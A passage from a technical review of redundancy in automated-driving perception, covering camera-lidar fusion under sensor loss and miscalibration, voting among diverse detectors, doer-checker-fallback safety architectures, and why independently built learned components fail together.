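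The loss was gradual at first. Deleting 30 percent of the lidar points lowered the fused network's score by only 1.3 points, and deleting 60 percent lowered it by 4.6. Real fog is probably harsher than random deletion, because it removes distant returns first and can add false ones. Distance also mattered. In one example, lidar with 90 percent deletion did not find an object until five samples later, after it had come closer. At nuScenes' two samples a second, that is about two and a half seconds, longer than the half-second interruption that made a collision unavoidable in the stopped-car case.

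A sensor that stops delivering data altogether is a harder test. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, removed one sensor completely and compared BEVFusion with two designs meant to survive this, UniBEV and their own SB-BEVFusion. The figures are again mAP:

| Network | Camera and lidar | Camera only | Lidar only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 1.1 | 56.4 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
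| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 20.0 | 64.5 |

Without lidar, BEVFusion found almost nothing, although its cameras worked perfectly and a camera-only version of the same architecture scored 35.6 in the tests by Kumar and colleagues. The network had never learned to use camera data without lidar. Without the camera, BEVFusion scored 56.4, compared with 64.7 for a lidar-only network. The two studies trained their networks separately, so the comparison is approximate, but the difference is large. On this evidence, adding the camera improved detection while both sensors worked, but a network that lost its camera performed worse than one that never had a camera.

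This dependence comes from training. If a network always receives both inputs, nothing in its training teaches it to work with one. Essl and colleagues trained their network on a shuffled mixture of camera-only, lidar-only and combined data, with one shared set of later layers. When a sensor is missing, the network skips the fusion step and passes on the remaining sensor's features. *MambaFusion* (2026) instead drops a sensor at random during training, with a probability of 15 percent. It kept 85.2 percent of its mAP without cameras and 67.3 percent without lidar, whereas BEVFusion, in the tests by Essl and colleagues, kept 84 percent without cameras and 2 percent without lidar.

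These remain losses in an average score, which does not show which objects disappeared or for how long.

### Faults that leave every sensor looking healthy

Calibration and timing faults are harder to notice than a dead lidar, because the camera image is sharp, the lidar scan is complete, and the error lies only in the relation between them. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort camera, lidar and radar faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, plus combinations of these. They have published 94 software routines that inject such faults into recorded data.

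Vibration can cause a calibration fault by shifting the sensors relative to each other. If a camera turns by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears 0.87 metres to the side. The camera and lidar boxes for a pedestrian half a metre wide then do not overlap. If the fusion rule requires both sensors to agree, the system drops the pedestrian from the object list, even though each sensor detected the pedestrian correctly. If the rule accepts a detection from either sensor, the system lists the same pedestrian twice.

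Timing faults have similar effects. The taxonomy includes radar processing delays that produce outdated target lists and software that loses data packets or puts frames in the wrong order. When a vehicle approaches a stopped car at 20 metres per second, a radar list that is 0.1 seconds old places the car 2 metres too far away.

Essl and colleagues simulated some of these faults at three severities. They measured performance with the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed. BEVFusion scored 70.3 with both sensors intact and 53.6 with no camera.

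| Simulated fault | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar misaligned in space | 58.4 | 49.4 | 42.4 |
| Camera and lidar misaligned in time | 62.8 | 53.9 | 46.8 |
| Camera fog | 64.8 | 59.8 | 34.5 |

With medium spatial misalignment, the network did worse with two working sensors than with the camera switched off. The same happened with severe timing errors and severe fog. If the fog affected only the images, as its label implies, a useless camera made the network worse even though its lidar was good. The mild result in Kumar and colleagues' soiling test therefore does not apply to every kind of camera problem.

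Training for missing sensors hardly helped under severe spatial misalignment, where the best overall variant of SB-BEVFusion scored 44.1 and BEVFusion scored 42.4. SB-BEVFusion's fallback starts when a sensor is absent, and both sensors were present in this test.

Contamination can also degrade several sensors at once. Possenti and colleagues list rain, snow, ice, mud, insects and condensation as affecting all three sensor types, because radar also transmits through a cover that dirt and water can coat. They also list compound faults, such as a worn lidar scanner operating in fog.

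They also observe that masking a degraded sensor through fusion does not identify it, so the hidden loss of redundancy that Avizienis and colleagues warned of can happen here too. Separate diagnostic software can compare the sensors and look for drift, and the taxonomy cites several such methods for vibration and heat.

### One fused picture, separate channels or cameras alone

The companies that build these systems disagree about how to use their sensors. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, argued in an August post that cameras "aren't enough". It combines cameras, lidar and radar into what it calls a "rich, redundant world view". Fortune (2025) reported three reasons why Waymo did not use its research model EMMA as a standalone driver: the absence of lidar and radar, cost, and the small number of image frames the model can process.

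In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), the camera maker Mobileye argued that fused sensors are complementary rather than redundant, since the car relies on all of them for a single picture of the world. Mobileye was developing one channel that used only cameras and another that used only radar and lidar. Each was meant to build its own picture and be able to drive without the other, and the company ran two separate test fleets to check this. Weast made the same case for Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, so the two statements are not separate support. According to Weast, a single fused channel designed to rely on all its sensors probably could not cope with mud on the front camera's lens or a radar confused by large metal plates on the road. With two channels, the unaffected one could keep driving.

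The experiments support part of this objection, since BEVFusion without lidar is the single channel that Weast warned about. But the weakness depends on training, and networks trained with missing sensors keep much more of their performance when a sensor is lost. If the sensors are split into separate channels, the system can no longer combine faint evidence from camera and lidar, and each channel has to be safe with fewer measurements than a fused one. Some information has no second source in either design. For example, neither radar nor lidar measures the colour of a traffic light.

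With two channels, the designer must again choose whether the car should brake when either channel detects an obstacle or only when both do. If either is enough, misses become rare but ghost detections nearly double. Mobileye called the camera channel the "backbone" and the radar and lidar channel a backup, but it gave no rule for disagreements between them. Its claim that two such channels together reach a very low failure rate depends on their failing independently, which needs to be examined separately.

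Tesla, by contrast, uses cameras alone, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar a "fool's errand" (Carscoops, *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand*, 2026). Defenders of this approach argue that a second type of sensor creates conflicts, and that a car with conflicting sensors is more dangerous than a car with one consistent source. The arithmetic and the misalignment tests partly support this argument, because accepting either sensor's report almost doubles the ghosts, and a badly aligned second sensor can be worse than none.

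The argument is weaker as a case against fusion in general. Removing a sensor ends the disagreement but doesn't correct the remaining sensor's errors. If the camera misses a stopped car and lidar reports it, the conflict is the only sign that something is wrong, and a camera-only car has no such sign. Overlapping cameras and successive images give that car some redundancy, but darkness, glare and the difficulty of judging distance affect them all. That difficulty partly explains the low camera-only score in the tests by Kumar and colleagues, though the score is for one published network, not Tesla's software.

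BMW's design combines the options, with a fused channel for ordinary driving and separate channels for emergencies. It needs three sensor types and three complete tracking chains, and the published version is for slow motorway traffic.

Deployment in 2026 favours fusion, at least for driverless cars. In February, Waymo (2026) announced fully autonomous operation of its sixth-generation system, which again uses cameras, lidar and radar. By August it had driven more than 200 million miles. According to *Waymo警告特斯拉纯视觉不安全 自动驾驶多传感器更可靠* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, Waymo had about 4,000 robotaxis in 14 US cities in early September and gave about 500,000 paid rides a week, while Tesla was still testing.

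This record is good evidence that fused sensing can support driverless service, but weaker evidence that cameras alone cannot, because Waymo's cars differ from Tesla's in much more than their sensors. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the question. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards the company promotes take advantage of its head start in testing and driving data.

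Tesla's mileage is hard to use for a different reason. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, notes that the company trains its system on data from customers' cars, whose drivers remain legally responsible. If an attentive driver brakes for a car that the cameras missed, the driver masks the error, so a collision-free mile does not show that the software absorbed its mistakes. A direct test would rerun recorded drives with and without lidar and radar and count how often the planned braking changes.

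## Voting and checking among diverse models

A second sensor helps when the first one recorded too little, but often the recording is good and the model misreads it. A camera image may show a stopped car clearly, and the detector still misses it because its training data held nothing like that car. Engineers can then add redundancy between models by having two or more models do the same task, on the same or different sensor data. The models have to differ in architecture, training data or method, because two copies of one network make the same errors on the same input.

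Engineers combine diverse models by voting or checking. In voting, the models are peers, and a rule computes one output from all their answers. In checking, a main channel controls the vehicle, a monitor checks its output, and a fallback takes over when the monitor rejects that output. A successful vote masks the error, but a check masks it only if the fallback drives as a correct main channel would have. Many fallbacks instead just stop the vehicle.

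### Votes on labels, boxes and plans

Voting is easiest when the models output labels. If two of three classifiers label a traffic sign "speed limit 60", that label has the majority. A majority is missing only when all three labels differ.

When models output lists of objects, the software must first decide which boxes describe the same object. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, group boxes that have the same class and an intersection over union of at least 0.5. Two boxes of equal size reach exactly 0.5 when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, which is 17 centimetres for a pedestrian half a metre wide. If the shift is larger, the software counts two objects with one vote each. It does the same when one model reports a cyclist and the other a pedestrian in the same place. A rule that requires both models to agree then removes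 a person whom both detected. Matching boxes by position alone and voting on the class afterwards would avoid this when the models disagree only on the class.

Driving plans are even harder to vote on, because two plans can differ and both be safe. If one model steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, neither plan has a majority, and the average of the two paths hits the obstacle. Mobileye makes this point in its presentation slides, and its alternative to voting, described below, never compares two plans. BMW's design avoids the problem by voting on whether to brake, which is a yes-or-no question.

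### Three rules and the limits on any vote

Nagao and Machida compare three rules for $N$ models:

- The affirmative rule keeps every object that at least one model reports.
- The consensus rule keeps objects that at least $N/2$ models report. Two votes out of four are enough, but five models need three.
- The unanimous rule keeps only objects that all $N$ models report.

They also propose two measures that describe a set of models before anyone has chosen a rule. For a test image $x$, let $O(x)$ contain every object that is really there or that some model reported. Let $E_i(x)$ contain the objects that model $i$ got wrong, whether by missing them or by reporting a ghost. Over a set $S$ of test images, coverage and certainty are

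$$Cov = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \frac{\left|\bigcap_i E_i(x)\right|}{|O(x)|}, \qquad Cer = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \frac{\left|\bigcup_i E_i(x)\right|}{|O(x)|}$$

Coverage is the average share of objects that at least one model gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. No vote can recover an object that every model gets wrong, and a sensible vote keeps what every model gets right. The reliability $R$ of any voting rule, meaning the share of objects on which its output is correct, therefore obeys

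$$Cer \leq R \leq Cov$$

Suppose an image shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Model A finds the person and the bicycle, model B finds only the person, and neither finds the dog. Coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. The affirmative rule gets two objects right and the unanimous rule gets one, so here they reach the limits set by coverage and certainty, respectively. The consensus rule matches the affirmative rule because one vote out of two meets its threshold of half.

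Now suppose that model B also reports a cat that is not there. Model A is right about the cat because it did not report one, so coverage is 3/4 and certainty is 1/4. The affirmative rule lists the person, the bicycle and the cat, and is right about two of the four objects. The unanimous rule lists only the person and is also right about two, the person and the cat. To reach 3/4, a rule would have to keep the bicycle and drop the cat. Each has exactly one vote, so counting votes cannot separate them, and the rule would need information about which model to trust.

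### Results from the simulator

Nagao and Machida recorded 2,000 images per camera in one town of the CARLA simulator and added detectors one at a time. The table gives coverage and certainty in percent, and each voting rule's mAP on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Detectors | Coverage | Certainty | Affirmative | Consensus | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| 2 | 90.4 | 72.5 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 52.1 |
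| 3 | 93.2 | 70.0 | 58.4 | 56.0 | 48.1 |
| 4 | 95.0 | 66.7 | 58.8 | 60.9 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 95.6 | 62.8 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 41.0 |

Each added detector raises coverage, but voting turns little of that coverage into a higher score. The best single detector, RetinaNet, scored 58.8. The best voting rule, which required two of the four detectors to agree, scored 60.9, about two points higher, but it meant running four networks instead of one.

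Tests of all 21 pairs and 35 triples of seven detectors were no more encouraging. The best two-out-of-three vote scored 57.1, so none of the 35 triples beat RetinaNet alone. FCOS and SSD had the highest coverage of any pair (92.9 percent), but under the affirmative rule they scored 55.1, below the 57.0 of FCOS alone. High coverage means the right answer is usually somewhere among the outputs, but a simple count often fails to pick it out.

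Engineers have to measure how well two detectors cover each other's errors, because they cannot infer it from the design of the networks. Nagao and Machida conclude that detectors with different architectures do this better than similar ones, and most of their figures fit that conclusion. The three pairings within the YOLO family covered only 84 to 86 percent. But the pairing with the lowest coverage, 84.2 percent, was SSD and YOLOv5n, which belong to different families.

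Running one detector on images from five cameras, mounted up to 60 centimetres either side of the centre, raised coverage to 90.3 percent but lowered the affirmative score from 52.2 to 38.7. The drop probably comes from matching, because a nearby object appears at a different place in each camera's image and every camera was scored against the objects visible to the central one.

Like the scores in the fusion tests, these do not show which objects were missed or for how long.

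### Weighted votes on traffic signs

A vote can give better models more influence. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, tried this with three classifiers on photographs of German traffic signs. They first gave every possible confusion between signs a penalty based on its danger. Serious errors, such as reading a speed limit of 20 as 70, got 10 points, minor errors got one, and harmless errors, such as mistaking a school crossing for a cycle crossing, got none. They then computed each classifier's average penalty on half of the 12,630 test images and made its weight inversely proportional to that average. The weights were 0.126, 0.301 and 0.573.

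With these weights, a vote on labels alone is pointless, because a model with 57 percent of the weight always wins. The published accuracy of this rule is a full point below that model's own, which must be a mistake. The weights matter only when the models also contribute their confidence. In soft voting, the software adds up the probabilities that the models assign to each sign. Suppose two models each give 50 percent to a limit of 60 and 45 percent to a limit of 80, while the third gives 1 percent to 60 and 98 percent to 80. A majority vote chooses 60, but soft voting chooses 80, by 1.88 to 1.01. This is an improvement only if the third model's confidence is justified, and neural networks can assign high probabilities to wrong answers.

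On the other half of the images, the best single classifier was right 98.13 percent of the time and made 17 serious errors. A plain majority vote was less accurate, at 97.88 percent, and made the same number of serious errors. When all three models disagreed, it used the weakest model's answer, which lowered its accuracy. Weighted soft voting reached 98.40 percent with 11 serious errors. It is plausible that weighted voting reduces serious errors, but chance could produce a difference of six in 6,315 images.

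### The doer, the checker and the fallback

A checker need not perform as well as the component it checks. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, in which a verified baseline controller takes over from a high-performance one when safety is threatened. In automated driving, engineers often call the parts doer, checker and fallback. The doer plans a path, and the checker tests it against safety rules, such as minimum distances. If the path fails, the fallback takes control, often with simple emergency braking.

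The errors a checker can catch depend on where it gets its information about the road. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety Shell*, surveyed the published variants. A checker that uses the doer's object list rejects a path that would hit a listed car but approves one that would hit a car missing from the list. A checker with its own perception rejects both paths unless it also misses the unlisted car.

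Mobileye's version has a primary, a guardian and a fallback. In its example, the primary predicts where the lane is, the guardian checks whether that prediction is valid, and the fallback makes its own prediction. The system uses the primary's prediction if it passes the check and the fallback's otherwise. Unlike an emergency brake, this fallback does the same job as the primary, and their predictions can differ without causing a conflict.

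Suppose each part fails with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the others. The system fails if the guardian accepts a wrong primary, if it rejects a correct primary and the fallback is wrong, or if it rejects a wrong primary and the fallback is wrong too. In each case at least two of the three parts have failed, so the probability is

$$3\epsilon^2(1-\epsilon) + \epsilon^3$$

This is the same as for a two-out-of-three vote, about 0.0003 for $\epsilon = 0.01$. Mobileye's theorem that the error shrinks with $\epsilon^2$ assumes independence. A guardian that learned from the same data as the primary may well accept the primary's errors.

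### The hazard of a false alarm

A fallback is seldom perfectly safe. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that stopping in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing is not a safe state. A checker that rejects a good plan therefore creates a danger that did not exist before. Let $D$ be the probability that the doer's plan is unsafe in some situation, $C$ the share of unsafe plans that the checker catches, $A$ the share of safe plans that it wrongly rejects, and $F$ the probability that the fallback itself causes a crash. Then

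$$P(\text{crash}) = D(1-C) + D\,C\,F + (1-D)\,A\,F$$

if every unsafe plan that gets through ends in a crash. Take invented but reasonable figures, with one unsafe plan in 10,000, a checker that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly rejects 1 percent of safe plans, and a fallback that causes a crash once in 100 uses. The three terms are 1, 0.09 and 10 in 100,000. The total of about 11 in 100,000 is higher than the 10 in 100,000 of the doer without any checker.

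Cutting the false alarms to 0.1 percent brings the total down to about 2 in 100,000. If the doer were ten times better, however, the checker would again be slightly harmful even at this lower false-alarm rate, because it would have fewer errors to catch but would reject just as many good plans.

### The Safety Shell

Hanselaar and colleagues propose replacing the simple fallback with additional complete channels, each with its own perception and planner. Their Safety Shell tests every channel's planned path against every channel's perception of the road. For each path, it computes the last safe intervention time, which is how long the vehicle can follow that path before emergency braking would come too late. It switches channels when this time becomes short, and brakes hard only if no channel offers a safe path.

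In one simulated case, the preferred channel placed a pedestrian well away from the road, while the second channel placed them at the kerb and about to cross. The last safe intervention was 1.6 seconds away. The limit for switching to the second channel was 1.5 seconds, so the software waited one 0.1-second step in case the disagreement resolved itself. It did not, and the second channel took over without an emergency stop. Waiting filters out brief errors, as a tracker's confirmation rule does, but braking that starts later has to be harder. At 20 metres per second, a channel that is to brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared has to take over about 1.6 seconds before full braking would be necessary.

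The researchers compared several designs at speeds from 29 to 90 km/h. The table gives the results for a missed pedestrian or vehicle, and the peak braking when only the second channel reported a ghost pedestrian.

| Design | Crashes, miss in one channel | Crashes, same miss in two channels | Trips completed, miss in one channel | Braking for a ghost (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 100% | 100% | 0% | – |
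| Checker with own perception, emergency stop | 0% | 100% | 0% | 8 |
| Planner limited to space that both perception systems consider free | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.6 |
| Two extra perception systems that enforce safe distances | 0% | 0% | 50% | 8 |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.2 |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.2 |

Every checker with its own perception prevented the crashes when only the main channel erred. However, the emergency stop ended the trip each time and braked fully for a ghost object, whereas the Safety Shell kept driving almost as a correct channel would have. The Safety Shell and the shared free space come closest to masking the main channel's errors.

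The zeros for three channels occur because the researchers left the third channel's perception intact. The simulation also gave the secondary channels more accurate perception than their simplified real counterparts would have. In a crowded street, several channels may each reject the others' paths, and Hanselaar and colleagues concede that this could leave the vehicle unable to move. They know of no method for measuring how different two channels are, so nobody can predict how often the "same miss in two channels" column applies.

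### What a lightweight monitor can see

A second complete channel is expensive, and many designers want a monitor small enough to run on a safety-certified processor. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) built one without any learned parts. It sorts lidar points into a grid and compares the grid with the main channel's object list. An occupied cell outside every listed object suggests a missed object, and a listed object over empty cells suggests a ghost. A separate check flags physically implausible jumps, turns or accelerations in each object's reported motion.

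They injected errors into a correct object list and recorded which ones the monitor caught reliably:

| Error | Lidar grid | Motion check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong position in every frame | From 0.4 m (20 cm cells) or 0.7 m (50 cm cells) | Not caught |
| Wrong position in single frames | About the same | From 0.4 m |
| Wrong speed in single frames | Not caught | From 2 m/s |
| Wrong speed in every frame | Not caught | Only from 6 m/s |

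The last row shows that the monitor misses a constant speed error of 5 metres per second, although Buerkle and colleagues consider an error of 3 metres per second typical of critical speed errors. A car ahead driving at 32 km/h could appear in the object list at 50 km/h throughout without triggering an alarm. Trackers have the same weakness. The grid also reliably catches only errors that place an object too far away. Errors that place it too close are harder to detect, but they mostly make the vehicle drive more cautiously.

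In tests with hidden objects, the monitor missed about a tenth of the position errors because the lidar could not reach those objects. Surfaces that absorb laser light would cause the same problem. If the main detector also uses lidar and misses a black car, the monitor's grid is empty there too, so the monitor does not catch the error.

The grid raised no false alarms until the position noise exceeded about 30 centimetres, and the motion check's false-alarm rate stayed below 5 in 1,000. If that rate applies to each object in each frame, a scene with 30 objects and ten frames a second could still produce up to 1.5 false alarms a second, and the vehicle could not brake for each of them. The experiment tested detection but not any response to it.

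### A fallback without machine learning

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs several learned models side by side and compares their object lists. It compares them only inside a zone around the vehicle that grows with its speed and follows its steering, so that the vehicle doesn't react to disagreements about distant objects. A majority of the models must confirm each object in the zone, and the software excludes a model that deviates too far. A neural network also monitors for scenes unlike the training data. If it finds one, the system is meant to switch to a simple geometric method that involves no learning. This method groups lidar points into clusters and treats box-shaped clusters as vehicles and cylindrical ones as pedestrians.

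The fallback's errors should differ from those of the learned models because it does not learn from training data. It should report an unfamiliar solid object as long as the lidar detects it, but it gives little information about what the object is.

Aslam and colleagues tested the two monitors separately in a car park, using a Volkswagen ID.3. In one test, a box with a poster of a car stood in the road. The camera model classified it as a truck, the lidar model assigned it no class, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. In the other, a person lay on the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the model on the recording from this test, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

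Two scenes show that the monitors can work, but they don't give a rate of misses or false alarms. With only two models there was no majority, so any serious disagreement had to end in a stop. An earlier version, tested on a model car in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024), also compared one camera model with one lidar model. If both models miss an object, their lists agree and the comparison raises no alarm. Only the anomaly monitor could then help, and its own training can have gaps. The design relies on switching to the geometric fallback in unfamiliar scenes, but the team has not yet validated that switch.

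### Checkers for end-to-end networks

The checkers described so far all examine a planned path or an object list. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes end-to-end driving as a single optimisation problem, in which the network finds whatever intermediate representations suit the task. The network has no separate tracker or fusion stage between the sensors and the steering, so a safety engineer cannot credit one with masking errors. Two protections remain outside the network. A later output can correct a brief error, as in the aircraft that taxis by camera, and a checker can reject a bad command or path.

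Several teams have added such a checker. In *SafetyNet* (2021), a rule-based layer replaces a learned planner's path when it leaves the road, comes too close to other road users or requires impossible steering. In simulation, this cut collisions by 95 percent but increased overly passive driving by 29.5 percent. The layer checks the planned path against the predicted paths of other road users, so it can react only to those that the perception system has detected.

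*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) attaches traffic-safety rules to the final command of a trained network without retraining it, and reports a 15 percent rise in task success. The guard works with any network that exposes its scene signals, but it depends on those signals. If the network misses a stopped car, the signals contain no car and no rule applies. Hanselaar and colleagues would class this as a checker that shares the doer's perception.

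A vision-language model, a large network that interprets images and text, could also serve as the safety layer. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) rejects this option because such models may respond slowly and may report things that are not there, and instead uses a planner based on optimisation and a store of explicit knowledge.

Public evidence for any of these combinations is thin. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, finds that most published work reports better benchmark results but gives no formal guarantees, and expects that practical systems will need runtime checks around the network. The developer Mobileye describes a "compound AI system" that separates sensing, planning and acting, adds analytic calculations such as safe distances and time to contact, and has redundancy in its sensors, algorithms and final fusion.

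Werling and colleagues describe a BMW design whose checker would suit an end-to-end system, though the design itself is not one. The sensor channels that vote on emergency braking need no signal from the driving channel, so the driving channel could be a network with no readable object list. The voting channels' misses, ghost detections and confirmation delays would then determine which of the network's errors lead to a crash.

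## Why learned components fail together

The calculations for fusion, voting and checking in the previous sections assumed that channels fail independently. The errors of learned components are usually correlated, meaning that they occur together more often than independent errors would, and even a small correlation cancels most of the benefit of a second channel.

### The joint failure probability of two channels

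Two channels fail independently if the probability that one is wrong is the same whether or not the other is wrong. The probability that both are wrong on the same input is then the product of their individual failure probabilities.

To allow for correlation, let each of two equal channels be wrong on a randomly chosen input with probability $p$, and let $P_{both}$ be the probability that both are wrong. The excess over independence, $P_{both} - p^2$, is the covariance of the two failures. Dividing it by $p(1-p)$, the variance of one channel's failures, gives the correlation coefficient $\rho$. It is 0 if the channels fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Solving for $P_{both}$ gives

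$$P_{both} = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p) \approx p^2 + \rho\,p$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$. For channels that are each wrong once in 1,000 inputs, the results are:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Probability that both channels are wrong | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 1,000-fold |
| 0.01 | 1.1 in 100,000 | 91-fold |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10-fold |
| 0.6 | 6 in 10,000 | 1.7-fold |
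| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | none |

Dividing the formula by $p$ gives the probability that the second channel is wrong when the first one is, which is about $p + \rho$. At a correlation of 0.6, the second channel is also wrong in about 60 percent of the cases where the first one is. Correlation starts to matter when it is about as large as $p$. With $p$ at 0.001, a correlation of 0.001 doubles the joint failure probability compared with independent channels.

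Making each channel more reliable does not remove the effect of correlated failures. If each of two channels becomes ten times less likely to fail, the probability that both fail together falls 100-fold when their failures are independent, but only tenfold when they have a correlation of 0.6.

When two channels differ in quality, the correlation between their errors can be modest even if the weaker channel shares every error of the stronger one. Suppose the strong channel is wrong once in 1,000 inputs, the weak one is wrong once in 100, and the weak one is wrong whenever the strong one is. The correlation is only 0.31 because the weak channel also makes many errors that the strong one does not, yet the weak channel never masks an error of the strong one. For unequal channels, it is therefore more useful to report the fraction of each channel's errors that the other shares.

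### Hard inputs defeat separate versions together

The classical explanation of correlated errors comes from research on ordinary software. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and a voter picks the majority output. They hoped that teams working apart would make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed that working apart does not guarantee this.

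Their model gives every input $x$ a number $\theta(x)$, the share of all the programs teams might write that would fail on $x$. Later authors call this the difficulty of the input. If two teams work entirely apart, both of their programs fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

$$P_{both} = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

where $p$ is the average difficulty, and so also the failure probability of a single program. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and the programs fail together more often than independent ones would. When one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, which makes a failure of the other program more likely too.

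The same reasoning applies to detectors. Suppose that 1 percent of scenes are difficult, for example because of a low sun ahead, and that each detector fails in one in ten of these scenes and in no others. Each detector then fails in 0.01 × 0.1 of all scenes, or one in 1,000. Two detectors both fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate for independent detectors. Their failures have a correlation of about 0.1, even though the detectors were developed separately and fail independently within any one scene. A two-out-of-three vote among such detectors fails in 280 scenes in a million, compared with three in a million if they were independent.

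Detectors' failures become more correlated as the difficulty is concentrated in fewer scenes. If every detector always fails on the same one scene in 1,000 and never on the others, each has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but the correlation is 1 and a second detector adds nothing. An unusual car that one detector misses in every frame is an example if other detectors miss it too.

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of how difficult inputs were, so they invented distributions that seemed reasonable to them. In one, each program fails on average on two in 10,000 inputs, and a tenth of all programs fail on the hardest inputs. A majority vote then needs 17 programs to bring its failure probability below one in a billion, whereas the independence formula predicts that five are enough.

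Adding versions can make a majority vote worse. If more than half of all possible versions fail on an input, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong. For example, if 60 percent of possible detectors miss an oddly shaped car, a randomly chosen detector has a 60 percent chance of missing it, a vote of three has a 65 percent chance and a vote of five has a 68 percent chance.

The model describes averages over all the versions that developers might produce, so two particular programs may fail on the same inputs or on entirely different ones. The theory gives a reason to expect correlation, but engineers still have to measure it between the two detectors in a given car.

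### When deliberate differences help

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all versions come from the same population, so they share one difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions that developers build with deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure probability becomes

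$$P_{both} = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than independent versions would.

For example, suppose half of the hard scenes in the example above are at night and half are in rain, and two teams each have time to remove half of their detector's failures. If both test on the same night recordings and fix every failure there, each detector still fails in 5 scenes in 10,000, all of them in rain, and both fail together in 5 scenes in 100,000. If one team fixes its night failures and the other its rain failures, each detector still fails in 5 scenes in 10,000, but they never fail together. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off,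 in which testing makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real application. One has appeared only in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. They still expect deliberate diversity to beat mere separation when the versions are equally reliable, because the inputs that are hard for one method will hardly ever be exactly those that are hard for another.

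Two versions built with different methods can fail together more often than two built with the better method if the other method produces much less reliable versions. In a two-out-of-three vote, mixing methods can be worse than using a single method, even when all the versions are equally reliable.

Littlewood and colleagues also discuss subsystems that use different physical inputs, as camera and lidar channels do. Using different inputs reduces the correlation between physical failures, such as broken sensors. Design faults in the processing may still be correlated, so any claim that their correlation is low needs separate evidence. For example, a lidar network and a camera network can both fail on an overturned lorry if neither has seen one in training.

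### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program was for a simplified anti-missile system and had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had already corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment exposed.

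Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong.

The 27 programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on 0.07 percent of inputs, and the worst failed on about 1 percent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the individual rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs, a difference of 100 standard deviations. On two inputs, eight programs failed together, and programs from different universities failed on some of the same inputs.

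About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. In another shared fault, programmers remembered that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 0 degrees but forgot the 180-degree case. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been most difficult, the students gave surprisingly similar answers, and Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes this kind of similarity.

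Voting still helped. In the researchers' later summary, a single program failed on average on 7 inputs in 10,000, and a vote of three programs failed on 4 in 100,000, a 17-fold improvement. Given the individual failure rates, a vote of three independent programs would have failed on about one in a million, an improvement of about 600-fold. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

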